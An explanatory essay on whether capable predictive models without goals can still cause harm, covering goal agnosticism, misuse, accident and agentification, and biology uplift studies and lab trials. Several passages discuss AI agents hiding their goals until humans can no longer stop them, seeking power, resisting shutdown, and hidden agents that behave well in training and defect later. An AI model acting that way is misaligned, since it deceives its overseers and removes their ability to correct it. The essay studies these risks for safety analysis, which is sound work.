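# Dangerous Capability Without Dangerous Goals in Predictive Models

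## What is a capable predictive model without goals?

A predictive model is a computer program that estimates how probable some data is, given other data. Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict how a text continues. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm, propose building very powerful systems through prediction alone, without later training that rewards a model for getting results. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with goals, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to stay switched on and gather resources, and people may be an obstacle to both. A model that only predicts would have no such reason to stay on or gather resources.

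Suppose a capable predictive model can be built without goals. It would still contain a great deal of knowledge, and people could ask it for harmful things. Its predictions could do damage that nobody intended. Someone could also build the model into a larger system that does pursue a goal. What exactly the model has and lacks determines how much danger remains, and whether it still makes sense to test it for dangerous abilities and set limits based on the results.

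### Prediction, capability and conditioning

Given the prompt "The kettle began to", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), perhaps 0.6 to "whistle", 0.3 to "boil", 0.01 to "sing", and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The training program then computes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, if that word was "whistle", and about 4.6 if it was "sing". The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text.

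This way of scoring favours accuracy over exaggeration. If p(w) is how often the word w follows the prompt and q(w) is the model's probability for it, the average loss is −Σ p(w) ln q(w), which is lowest exactly when q equals p. If "whistle" follows in 60 per cent of cases and "boil" in the rest, a model that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The formula has no term for what happens after the prediction, such as whether a reader liked it or acted on it.

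Predicting text well requires more than familiarity with common phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a text that poses 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. A model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue this text correctly. Multiplying is then one of the model's capabilities, meaning things that people can get it to do with reasonable effort, whether or not it does them by default. A base model, which is a language model trained only on prediction, may have a capability without showing it in response to a given prompt. For example, it may follow an exam question with another exam question, because exam papers often list questions that way. A different prompt would have drawn out the answer.

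Conditioning means choosing a model's input to narrow its output. Marks and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request. The base model continued the pattern and so behaved as a rudimentary assistant, although the researchers had not changed the model itself.

The word "goal" also needs a definition, or every program that does anything will count as having one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. An image classifier trained with the log loss is not, though it would be if its developer artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. By this definition, a model of the distribution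 of human text has no goal.

### Goal agnosticism

*FAQ* (2023), by porby, an author on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a stricter definition and introduces the term "goal agnosticism" for it. A system must satisfy two clauses to meet this definition.

- **The sampling clause.** A random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that resist correction.
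- **The preference clause.** The system cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The description that fits best is an agent whose utility function covers only the mapping from inputs to outputs.

The preference clause uses decision theory's idea of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise. A predictor may in a thin sense "want" to give the right output for each input, but it fully controls its output, so this want gives it no reason to change anything else. For porby, "negligible" means a chance far smaller than one in a thousand, closer to that of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the original).

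porby uses a thought experiment about two programs to explain why both clauses are needed. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to output whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. Both are placed in a box with a switch that runs InertBot when set to the left and DevilBot when set to the right. The box passes the preference clause because what it pursues depends wholly on the switch, and turning the box on doesn't commit it to any goal. It fails the sampling clause badly because setting the switch by coin toss would run DevilBot half the time.

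A broad language model, on porby's account, resembles a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. The number is an illustration and nobody has measured it. The reasoning behind it is that a model trained on recipes, court records, love letters and computer code has so many ways to continue that a blind draw almost never lands on a competent world-wrecker. (A story about a DevilBot does not count. The output would have to carry out the DevilBot's optimising.)

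Goal agnosticism depends heavily on the breadth of what a model predicts. porby accepts that a predictor that perfectly reproduced one particular human in all conditions would not be goal agnostic, because humans have preferences about the world and the copy would act on them. Training a model to predict is therefore not enough to make it goal agnostic.

The definition also doesn't cover how hard it is to find the bad position on purpose. porby says directly that the sampling clause covers someone who samples at random, and that systems can satisfy it while differing greatly in how easily a user could specify a dangerous agent. The clause is reassuring about accidents but much less so about a person looking for DevilBot, since prompts are not random draws and these models are useful precisely because good settings are easy to find.

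### The predictor and the agents it simulates

Chess shows how a system without goals can produce goal-directed behaviour. If a predictor is asked to continue a game between two very strong players, the probable next moves are strong, so its output beats most humans. A reader can forecast these moves well by assuming that they come from a player who wants to win. That player is a simulated agent, meaning a character or author whose behaviour the predictor reproduces and who may have goals that the predictor lacks. If the same predictor is given the first half of a recipe instead, its output no longer reflects a wish to win.

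The same separation appears in ordinary prose. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David schemes against her by writing a lukewarm reference that hurts her chances. The model had to represent David's ambitions to write him, but that does not by itself give the model a goal about who gets the job. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on AI that accepts correction, porby distinguishes goal-seeking in the sequence of outputs from goal-seeking in the model that generates them.

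porby partly accepts the objection that the distinction doesn't matter if a predictor and an agent produce the same outputs. A predictor conditioned to output only catastrophic sequences would cause a catastrophe, just as a malicious agent would. But the two differ in what they do by default and in their effects outside the task. porby compares the chess-playing predictor with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and searches for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing to a human, with no other consideration. Both win at chess, but the machine may also find ways of not losing that involve the opponent, the building or the power grid, whereas the predictor simulates a player with the habits of people who just play the game. The distinction therefore matters a good deal for accidents, but it matters less the more precisely a user can make the predictor simulate the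 agent he wants.

### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the risk of humans losing control of it, and that removing any one of them would avert most forms of that risk. Each is a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the means of acting on the world and the range of choices among them, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Goal-directedness is the preference for some outcomes over others.

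The proposed Scientist AI design removes goal-directedness and also limits the system's affordances to outputting probabilities, as a second safeguard in case the first is imperfect. It keeps intelligence, because a predictor without it would be useless.

People can supply the two missing pillars from outside the model. The same paper notes that an untuned language model can be used to pursue goals with suitable scaffolding, which is ordinary software that feeds the model observations and carries out its outputs. At each step, the software puts a goal into the input text, and the model generates what a human with that goal would probably have written. The goal is then in the prompt and the surrounding system, and the model provides the competence. The argument from the three pillars also covers only loss of control, and leaves open which other harms require a goal inside the model. The paper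 itself lists designing biological weapons among the ways a user could misuse a Scientist AI.

### How a predictor can exceed its sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a model trained to imitate people can become better than the people it imitates. If it can't, their ability would put a ceiling on the intelligence pillar. The researchers trained several small language models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written records of human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at each of three levels of strength. A game counted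 as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, above every player in their data, but the model with the 1500 cut-off did not surpass the best players in its data.

The explanation lies in how the researchers drew moves from the models. A model that has learned its data perfectly outputs the average of the players' distributions over moves. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this under the assumption that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The model can outperform every player when the user lowers the temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest move. Suppose several players each find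 the right move 60 per cent of the time and scatter their mistakes over many others. Copying them in proportion gives the right move 60 per cent of the time. Always taking the most probable move, as the model does at the lowest temperature, amounts to a majority vote among the players and gives the right move every time.

The measurements are consistent with this account. Near zero temperature, the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent at the ordinary setting. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. The account also fits the failure of the 1500 model. Its data had less variety of moves, and stronger players seem to share more of their errors, which a vote cannot remove.

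This is good evidence that a model trained by imitation can outperform its best source, but weak evidence that it can become superhuman. The players had modest skill, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Their second proof may be more relevant to models trained on wide-ranging text. It shows that if each expert is excellent in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, a low-temperature model beats all of them on any test that spans two areas. Real specialists do not guess at random outside their fields, but a model trained on the writings of chemists, engineers and programmers does combine expertise that few individuals have together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that speed, computer search and tool use give further advantages, but does not test this experimentally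 on predictors.

### Which present systems fit

Base models and many scientific design models come closest to this description. Developers train the design models in much the same way as base models, but on protein or DNA sequences instead of sentences. These models output probable sequences and have no assistant character. If a developer then rewards designs for hitting some target, the training is no longer purely predictive.

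The leading assistants and agents of 2026 are not clearly predictive models without goals. After training them to predict, their developers apply heavy reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards based on human ratings favour outputs for their effect on the raters, and argues for a predictor trained without any such signal. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise distinguishes current frontier models from a predictor that training never rewards for the consequences of its outputs.

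It is less certain how far this training moves a model from goal agnosticism. In 2023 porby judged that ChatGPT and Claude 2 had departed from the ideal only slightly. One sign was that fine-tuning had worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often it was right. He treated this as an odd side effect, not as proof of goal-seeking. He was more worried about heavy reinforcement on distant, sparse rewards, where a model is rewarded only for success at the end of a long task and many different learned goals would earn the reward. Developers have since moved toward this kind of training, so his 2023 judgment does not carry over to the agents of 2026.

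Marks and colleagues think that less has changed and that an assistant is still largely a predictor, which later training has settled on one character, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. Even so, the preference clause becomes doubtful. A base model plays the Assistant only when a prompt calls for it, but in the finished product the character, with whatever preferences it has, is there before the user types anything.

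## Which harms need a model with its own goals, and which do not?

Deliberate harm requires both an ability and an aim. A capable model without goals has only the ability, but a user could supply the aim, or someone could later build it into a larger system. A model with its own goals could supply the aim itself. Some harms need no aim. A single outcome, such as a regional blackout, could happen in any of these four ways.

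| Route | Who supplies the aim | How a blackout could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Own goals | The model | A model seizes control of the grid to secure electricity for its own computers, and cuts off a city |
| Misuse | A user | An extortionist asks the model for code that breaks into the grid's control systems, and runs it |
| Accident | Nobody | An engineer asks for a maintenance script, and the model reproduces a mistake that people often make in such scripts |
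| Agentification | A system built around the model | A power company connects the model to software that pursues lower costs, and the system shuts down plants it should have kept in reserve |

Only the blackout in the first row requires a model with its own goals. The routes can overlap, since an extortionist might build an agent to carry out the extortion.

### The worries that disappear

Self-preservation, power-seeking and strategic deception disappear when a system has no goal for them to serve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that while an agent is weaker than people, its best strategy may be to hide its goals and behave well until people can no longer stop it. Even an agreement that benefited both sides might last only until then.

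In the *FAQ*, porby argues that tools for reading a model's internals have a chance of working even on a very capable predictor. Unlike an agent that knows people are inspecting it, a predictor prefers no outcome to any other, so it has no reason to disguise its internal workings. He also argues automatic monitors that halt a system when its output looks wrong may be good enough when nothing is working against them, though they would be a poor defence against a superintelligence trying to get past them.

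It helps a lot that a predictor has no motive to escape correction, because a model with that motive could undermine the other safeguards too, including the tests people use to decide whether it is safe. But the predictor still has its skills. It can write a convincing lie for a character who lies, and a fraudster can send that lie to a victim. Monitors also become less reliable once a user is trying to get past them.

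### The routes that remain

Misuse is the simplest case of a harm that does not need a model with its own goals. Someone who wants a weapon needs instructions that work, and those instructions are just as useful to him if the model has no goal involving the weapon.

Accidents are harder to classify, because one can describe almost any of them as somebody's mistake. A commenter on the *FAQ* argued that a lack of goals is itself dangerous. The commenter reasoned that a careful agent would think hard before taking an irreversible step, since it has something to lose, while a system that cares about no outcome might help to start something vast that nobody wanted, such as self-replicating machines that run out of control. porby agreed that this could happen but classed it as accidental misuse by people who failed to condition the model to simulate an agent that checks with them before doing anything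 drastic. They disagree mostly about the label, since nobody intended the harm on either description.

The *FAQ* also considers a user who asks for a really good recipe and receives a script that starts a powerful agent when he runs it. porby replies that a capable predictor can infer that nobody asking for a recipe wants this, so people who try to make the model behave should be able to avoid such failures. This is plausible for ordinary requests, but less reassuring when the user cannot tell a good answer from a disastrous one.

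Scaffolding can turn a predictive model into part of an agent, and so can a person who keeps asking the model for the next step and reporting what happened. The whole system then has a goal, and therefore a reason to avoid being switched off, so worries about self-preservation and power-seeking can return.

porby expects companies to be wary of building strong optimisers, because an optimiser with a badly specified goal tends to produce results that its owner can't use. He adds that this is no guarantee against somebody doing it anyway, and grants that competition favours whoever gets a strong optimiser to work. Further training can also turn a predictor into an agent. Developers often penalise an agent during this training for straying from the original predictive model, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty does not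 reliably control what an advanced agent does.

### The ingredients of extreme risk

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an influential proposal for testing AI models, also separates ability from aim. It addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption, and recommends that developers run two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find and exploit software flaws, manipulate people, help build weapons, or copy itself to other computers. Alignment evaluations measure how likely the model is to use those capabilities harmfully across a range of situations.

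*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) describes extreme risk as a combination of ingredients. A cyberattack, for example, might require someone to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and avoid detection afterwards. The model does not have to provide all of these skills, because the user may already have some and can get others from hired workers or other AI systems. The paper's final ingredient is using these capabilities to cause harm, which can come from the user (misuse), the model (a failure of alignment) or a mixture of both.

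"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is poorly aligned. Showing that a model has no goals rules out misalignment but not misuse. A goalless model that could help someone cause extreme harm is therefore still highly dangerous under the rule.

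The absence of goals matters more when a developer wants to release such a model. Shevlane and colleagues would then require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. A goal-agnostic predictor should do well on much of the second requirement. By default, it would not pursue long-term aims of its own, seek power or resist being shut down, all of which they would test for. But they would also test whether the model resists malicious users who try to reach its dangerous capabilities, and a plain predictor has no reason to resist them.

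The rule classifies models by what they could do and ignores how likely anyone is to use them that way, so a model kept in a company's data centre is classified the same way as one that anybody can download. It also misses most of the accident route, because Shevlane and colleagues set aside harms from models that do important work incompetently and harms that depend heavily on wider social and economic forces. They cover part of agentification by asking developers to retest a released model when they train it further or connect it to new tools, but this does not cover outsiders who do the same with a copy.

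### What the proponents concede

Proponents of goalless predictors do not claim that a lack of goals prevents misuse. In answer to question 38 of the *FAQ*, on how goal agnosticism stops misuse if bad actors get access to a strong system, porby writes, "By itself, it doesn't!" He thinks people should treat the core capabilities of a sufficiently strong goal agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons.

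In the comments below the *FAQ*, porby put his probability of doom at about 30 per cent and attributed 75 to 80 per cent of it to misuse. That is about 23 percentage points for misuse and 7 for everything else, so eliminating every danger except misuse would still leave at least three-quarters of the risk. These figures are one person's guesses, and the split probably reflects his view that the industry will move towards roughly goal agnostic designs because they are more useful. Someone who expects developers to build models with goals would give misuse a smaller share.

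The claims for the Scientist AI have a similar limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that removing one of the three pillars of agency should avert most forms of loss of control, but that preventing misuse takes further measures, including technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that his mathematical guarantee is that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord", and that it does not cover bad people using the AI for bad ends.

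Bengio also said in the interview that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. The host, Rob Wiblin, lists both catastrophic misuse and this concentration of power in his written summary as possibly more likely than accidental loss of control. Bengio explained his ranking by saying that he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. His ranking is therefore less persuasive to anyone who doubts that his design will work or that companies will adopt it in time.

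Concentration of power is a harm from misuse, but the company or government that controls the model may be the one misusing it. Restricting public access would not protect against that, and could strengthen the controller's position.

### The argument that imitation is safe

The case for reassurance is strongest for models that imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very advanced model trained to predict what a human would do, and to act accordingly, would probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A model that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an advanced model towards good imitation.

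Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the model developing its own goals and taking control of the output. In one, a hidden agent imitates well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its real goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would need another part to do the actual imitating. The hidden agent's only useful job during training would be to approve that part's output, which doesn't require an agent, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They are less confident in this reply than in others because it depends on how developers build future networks.

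Another argument is that planning ability alone leads to takeover, because a model that can simulate a person making plans must be able to make plans itself. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan inside a model has no effect until someone carries it out. If the plan is to obtain computers, for example, someone still has to send the emails and make the payments. This is a good reply to the argument, but it gives little reason to think agentification is safe, because scaffolding is the software that would send the emails.

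A user could deliberately prompt the model with a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. The model would continue the story as a human author would, and no human author knows how to take over the world. Because human ability is limited in this way, the output would be safe even if it were connected to the internet.

The same may be true of their main argument. Perhaps nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. If so, history is weak evidence of what a person with far greater abilities would do. Most people would presumably still refuse to cause extinction, but given the record of human ambition, we can be less confident that they would refuse to become tyrants.

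Predictors may also exceed the abilities on which this safety depends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A predictor could do so if its input implied that there were people more capable than any it had seen, because it could then predict what they would write. Its output would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce, but that limit is much higher. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Cohen also co-wrote, warns that an agent with ordinary human self-preservation instincts could be dangerous if it had superhuman abilities.

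Cohen and Hutter mainly address harm from a model with its own goals, and they consider only one such harm, extinction after an imitator takes control. They do not analyse cases where a person uses an imitator to design a weapon. They conclude that regulators may safely treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term, and should not let burdensome rules for imitation learners delay restrictions on long-term planners. That is reasonable for rules aimed at loss of control, but their argument gives no grounds for relaxing rules aimed at misuse.

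### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how the routes combine. Suppose that over some period a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, 0.5 per cent through accident, 1.5 per cent through agentification and 4 per cent through its own goals. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.985 × 0.96) ≈ 7.8 per cent.

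Taking away the model's goals removes the last factor, 0.96, and roughly halves the total risk, to about 3.95 per cent, although three of the four routes remain just as dangerous.

Now suppose that this success reassures the developer, who releases the model more widely and with fewer controls, and that the chances of misuse and agentification both double. The total becomes

1 − (0.96 × 0.995 × 0.97) ≈ 7.3 per cent,

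which is nearly where it started. If the two chances rose by a factor of slightly more than 2.1, the whole benefit would be gone.

The result depends on the size of the risk from the model's own goals. If that risk had been 10 per cent instead of 4, the original total would have been about 13.6 per cent, and removing the goals would have cut that total almost in half, even after the wider release.

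## Can a model that only answers questions help someone cause mass harm?

The 2 per cent chance of misuse in the last example was invented. A realistic figure would depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. A model can contain a lot of dangerous knowledge and still give little uplift if users could find the same information in a library or can't act on it. Researchers have studied uplift closely for biological weapons, where one success could kill a very large number of people and the model would only have to answer questions.

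The language models in these studies were assistants, not base models. A beginner would find a base model harder to question, but it has much the same knowledge, and users can get at that knowledge by including sample conversations in the prompt. The results should therefore apply fairly well to a capable predictor, at least for users who know how to prompt one.

### Facts, troubleshooting and designs

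Suppose a student wants to grow human cells in a dish, a routine and harmless exercise. She needs facts such as what the cells feed on and how warm to keep them. A textbook has these, so a model mainly saves her the time of looking them up.

A student's cells die on the third day of an experiment. The cause could be contamination, rough handling or a bad batch of nutrients, and she can't tell which from the textbook. An experienced colleague would look at the dish and make a good guess. Much of this troubleshooting skill is tacit knowledge, which people have but rarely write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera counts muscle memory and sense memory as part of it and argues that lab skills come from hands-on mentoring. Although a model can't give the student steady hands, it can suggest what went wrong if she describes the dish or uploads a photograph.

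Unlike a search engine, a model can also supply a new design, such as a molecule or protein that nobody has made before.

The alternatives to a model for someone planning harm depend on the help he needs. He can look up many facts himself. For troubleshooting, he would otherwise have to recruit a skilled person, who might refuse or go to the police. For a new design, he might need a team of specialists, who might still fail to produce one.

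### What a test score measures

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, focuses on troubleshooting. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed it, the test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, some of which require reading an image. It excludes overtly hazardous material. In the usual format, the person or model must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

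Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on the test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52 per cent, higher than any expert had scored.

These scores are good evidence that models contain practical knowledge that few people have. They don't measure uplift, which would require comparing a person who has the model with the same person without it. The expert who wrote each question has also already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and put the correct answers on the list. A beginner at a laboratory bench would have to notice that something was wrong, decide which details mattered, and then carry out the advice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on part of the test, accordingly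 treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to complete a biological attack.

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper about which biological questions models should refuse, distinguishes between tests of recall, tests on research tasks, and uplift studies, which measure whether AI changes what people can do. Test scores could overstate uplift, but they could also understate it, because a user can talk to several models for hours and ask follow-up questions, while a test usually records one answer to one question.

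*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent for the internet-only group and over 17 per cent for the group with language models. The headline result, a 4.16-fold improvement, is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

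On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. The effect is large, but only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the question-and-answer tests. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time.

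Two other results help explain where the improvement came from. Models working alone often beat novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2 per cent and the assisted novices 25.3 per cent. People evidently lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than novices without them (53.4 against 58.2 per cent). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and suspect that participants therefore had to read the source but not search for it. If so, much of a model's help on such tasks consists of finding the right source. The virology result is less reliable than the rest because the instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests.

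In its own trials of planning, Anthropic found notable uplift from its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. But Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, and a good plan still has to work in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the benefit extends to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

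The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

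The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who stayed the course | 79.7% | 62.5% |

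The groups differed by one person on the main measure. The model group had more success growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner, but the difference in success was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of the internet group. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40 and 30 per cent.

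So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 40 and 19 per cent. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence against the dramatic effect that many experts expected, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

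After the planned analysis turned out to be uninformative, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. From this post hoc analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling, although the chance of some benefit was about 85 per cent under their statistical model.

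An estimate for a single task is also a poor guide to a whole project. If a project needed three separate successes, and a model multiplied the chance of each by 1.42, the chance of completing the project would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range from 0.4 to 18. This calculation assumes that the successes are independent, which is unlikely because a careful person tends to do well at all the tasks. The completion figures for the core tasks show no such multiplication, but nine successes are too few to rule it out.

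The partial results show a clearer benefit from the models. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not often to finish them.

### Poor advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked practical skill that no text could give them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because videos show how to hold and move things. But the models also often recommended the wrong DNA or chemicals in the assembly task, and a novice was unlikely to notice these errors.

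*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a review of the participants' conversations and notebooks by researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The first step of the assembly task required no handwork. Participants had to work out which ready-made pieces of DNA would fit together, and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as solving this step. Only 12 of them went on to make the right product, so the success rate at the bench seemed to be about 21 per cent, and the difficulty seemed to lie in the handwork.

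But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, with the right ones among them. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have made the product. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who worked out a correct plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, a large part of the failure came from wrong information, which a better model can correct.

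Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They tested the models' advice but did not try it with new participants, so they have not shown that more people would succeed.

### What the trial can tell us about 2026 models

The trial measured how much models from mid-2025 helped novices who worked alone for eight weeks. Participants received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so the work was easier than it would be in reality. But a determined person could take longer, find collaborators or learn to use the models better. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. People who uploaded more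 images did not do better at growing cells, however, so it is unclear how much not uploading images hurt the results. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by early November 2026, partly because such trials are slow. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the earlier trial's organisers says that it took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models during it. He proposes running trials about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. Low scores on those tests could help rule out danger before models overtook experts, but high scores neither rule it out nor establish it.

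The indirect evidence on newer models is mixed. They score higher on tests and give better advice on the DNA puzzle. But *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which reflected the laboratory's actual decisions. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. A novice, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such a hint. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study is a company's preprint and each agent tried each task once.

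Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the 2025 result and asked them about a repeat. The median forecast for the model group was a 7 per cent success rate in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high, so they may have overcorrected. They also made these forecasts before the new analysis of the transcripts.

People with some training may gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they checked this only for the cell-growing task, and almost all their participants were beginners. Their trial therefore does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist,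 who needs less help to become dangerous. The METR essay calls for pilot studies of expert uplift but says they will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### Models that design molecules and genomes

Chemical and biological design models are the clearest case of a dangerous capability without a dangerous goal. A protein design model, for example, takes a description of the protein someone wants and outputs candidates that fit it, and nobody thinks the model has goals of its own.

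In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed how easily a person can redirect such a system. Their drug-discovery software proposed new molecules and scored each one, with predicted toxicity lowering the score. When the researchers reversed only the toxicity term, the software favoured toxic molecules, with the same chemical knowledge it had used to avoid them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, calls the modification trivial.

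The software pursued a target, but a person had set that target in the score. A model needs the same knowledge to avoid poisons as to find them, so removing the danger by deleting what it had learned about toxicity would also have made it worse at designing safe drugs. The demonstration does not show that the resulting molecules would work as weapons, because the scores are only predictions and someone would still have to make the substance. The same survey notes that laws and treaties also make it hard for researchers to test whether AI-designed toxins are effective.

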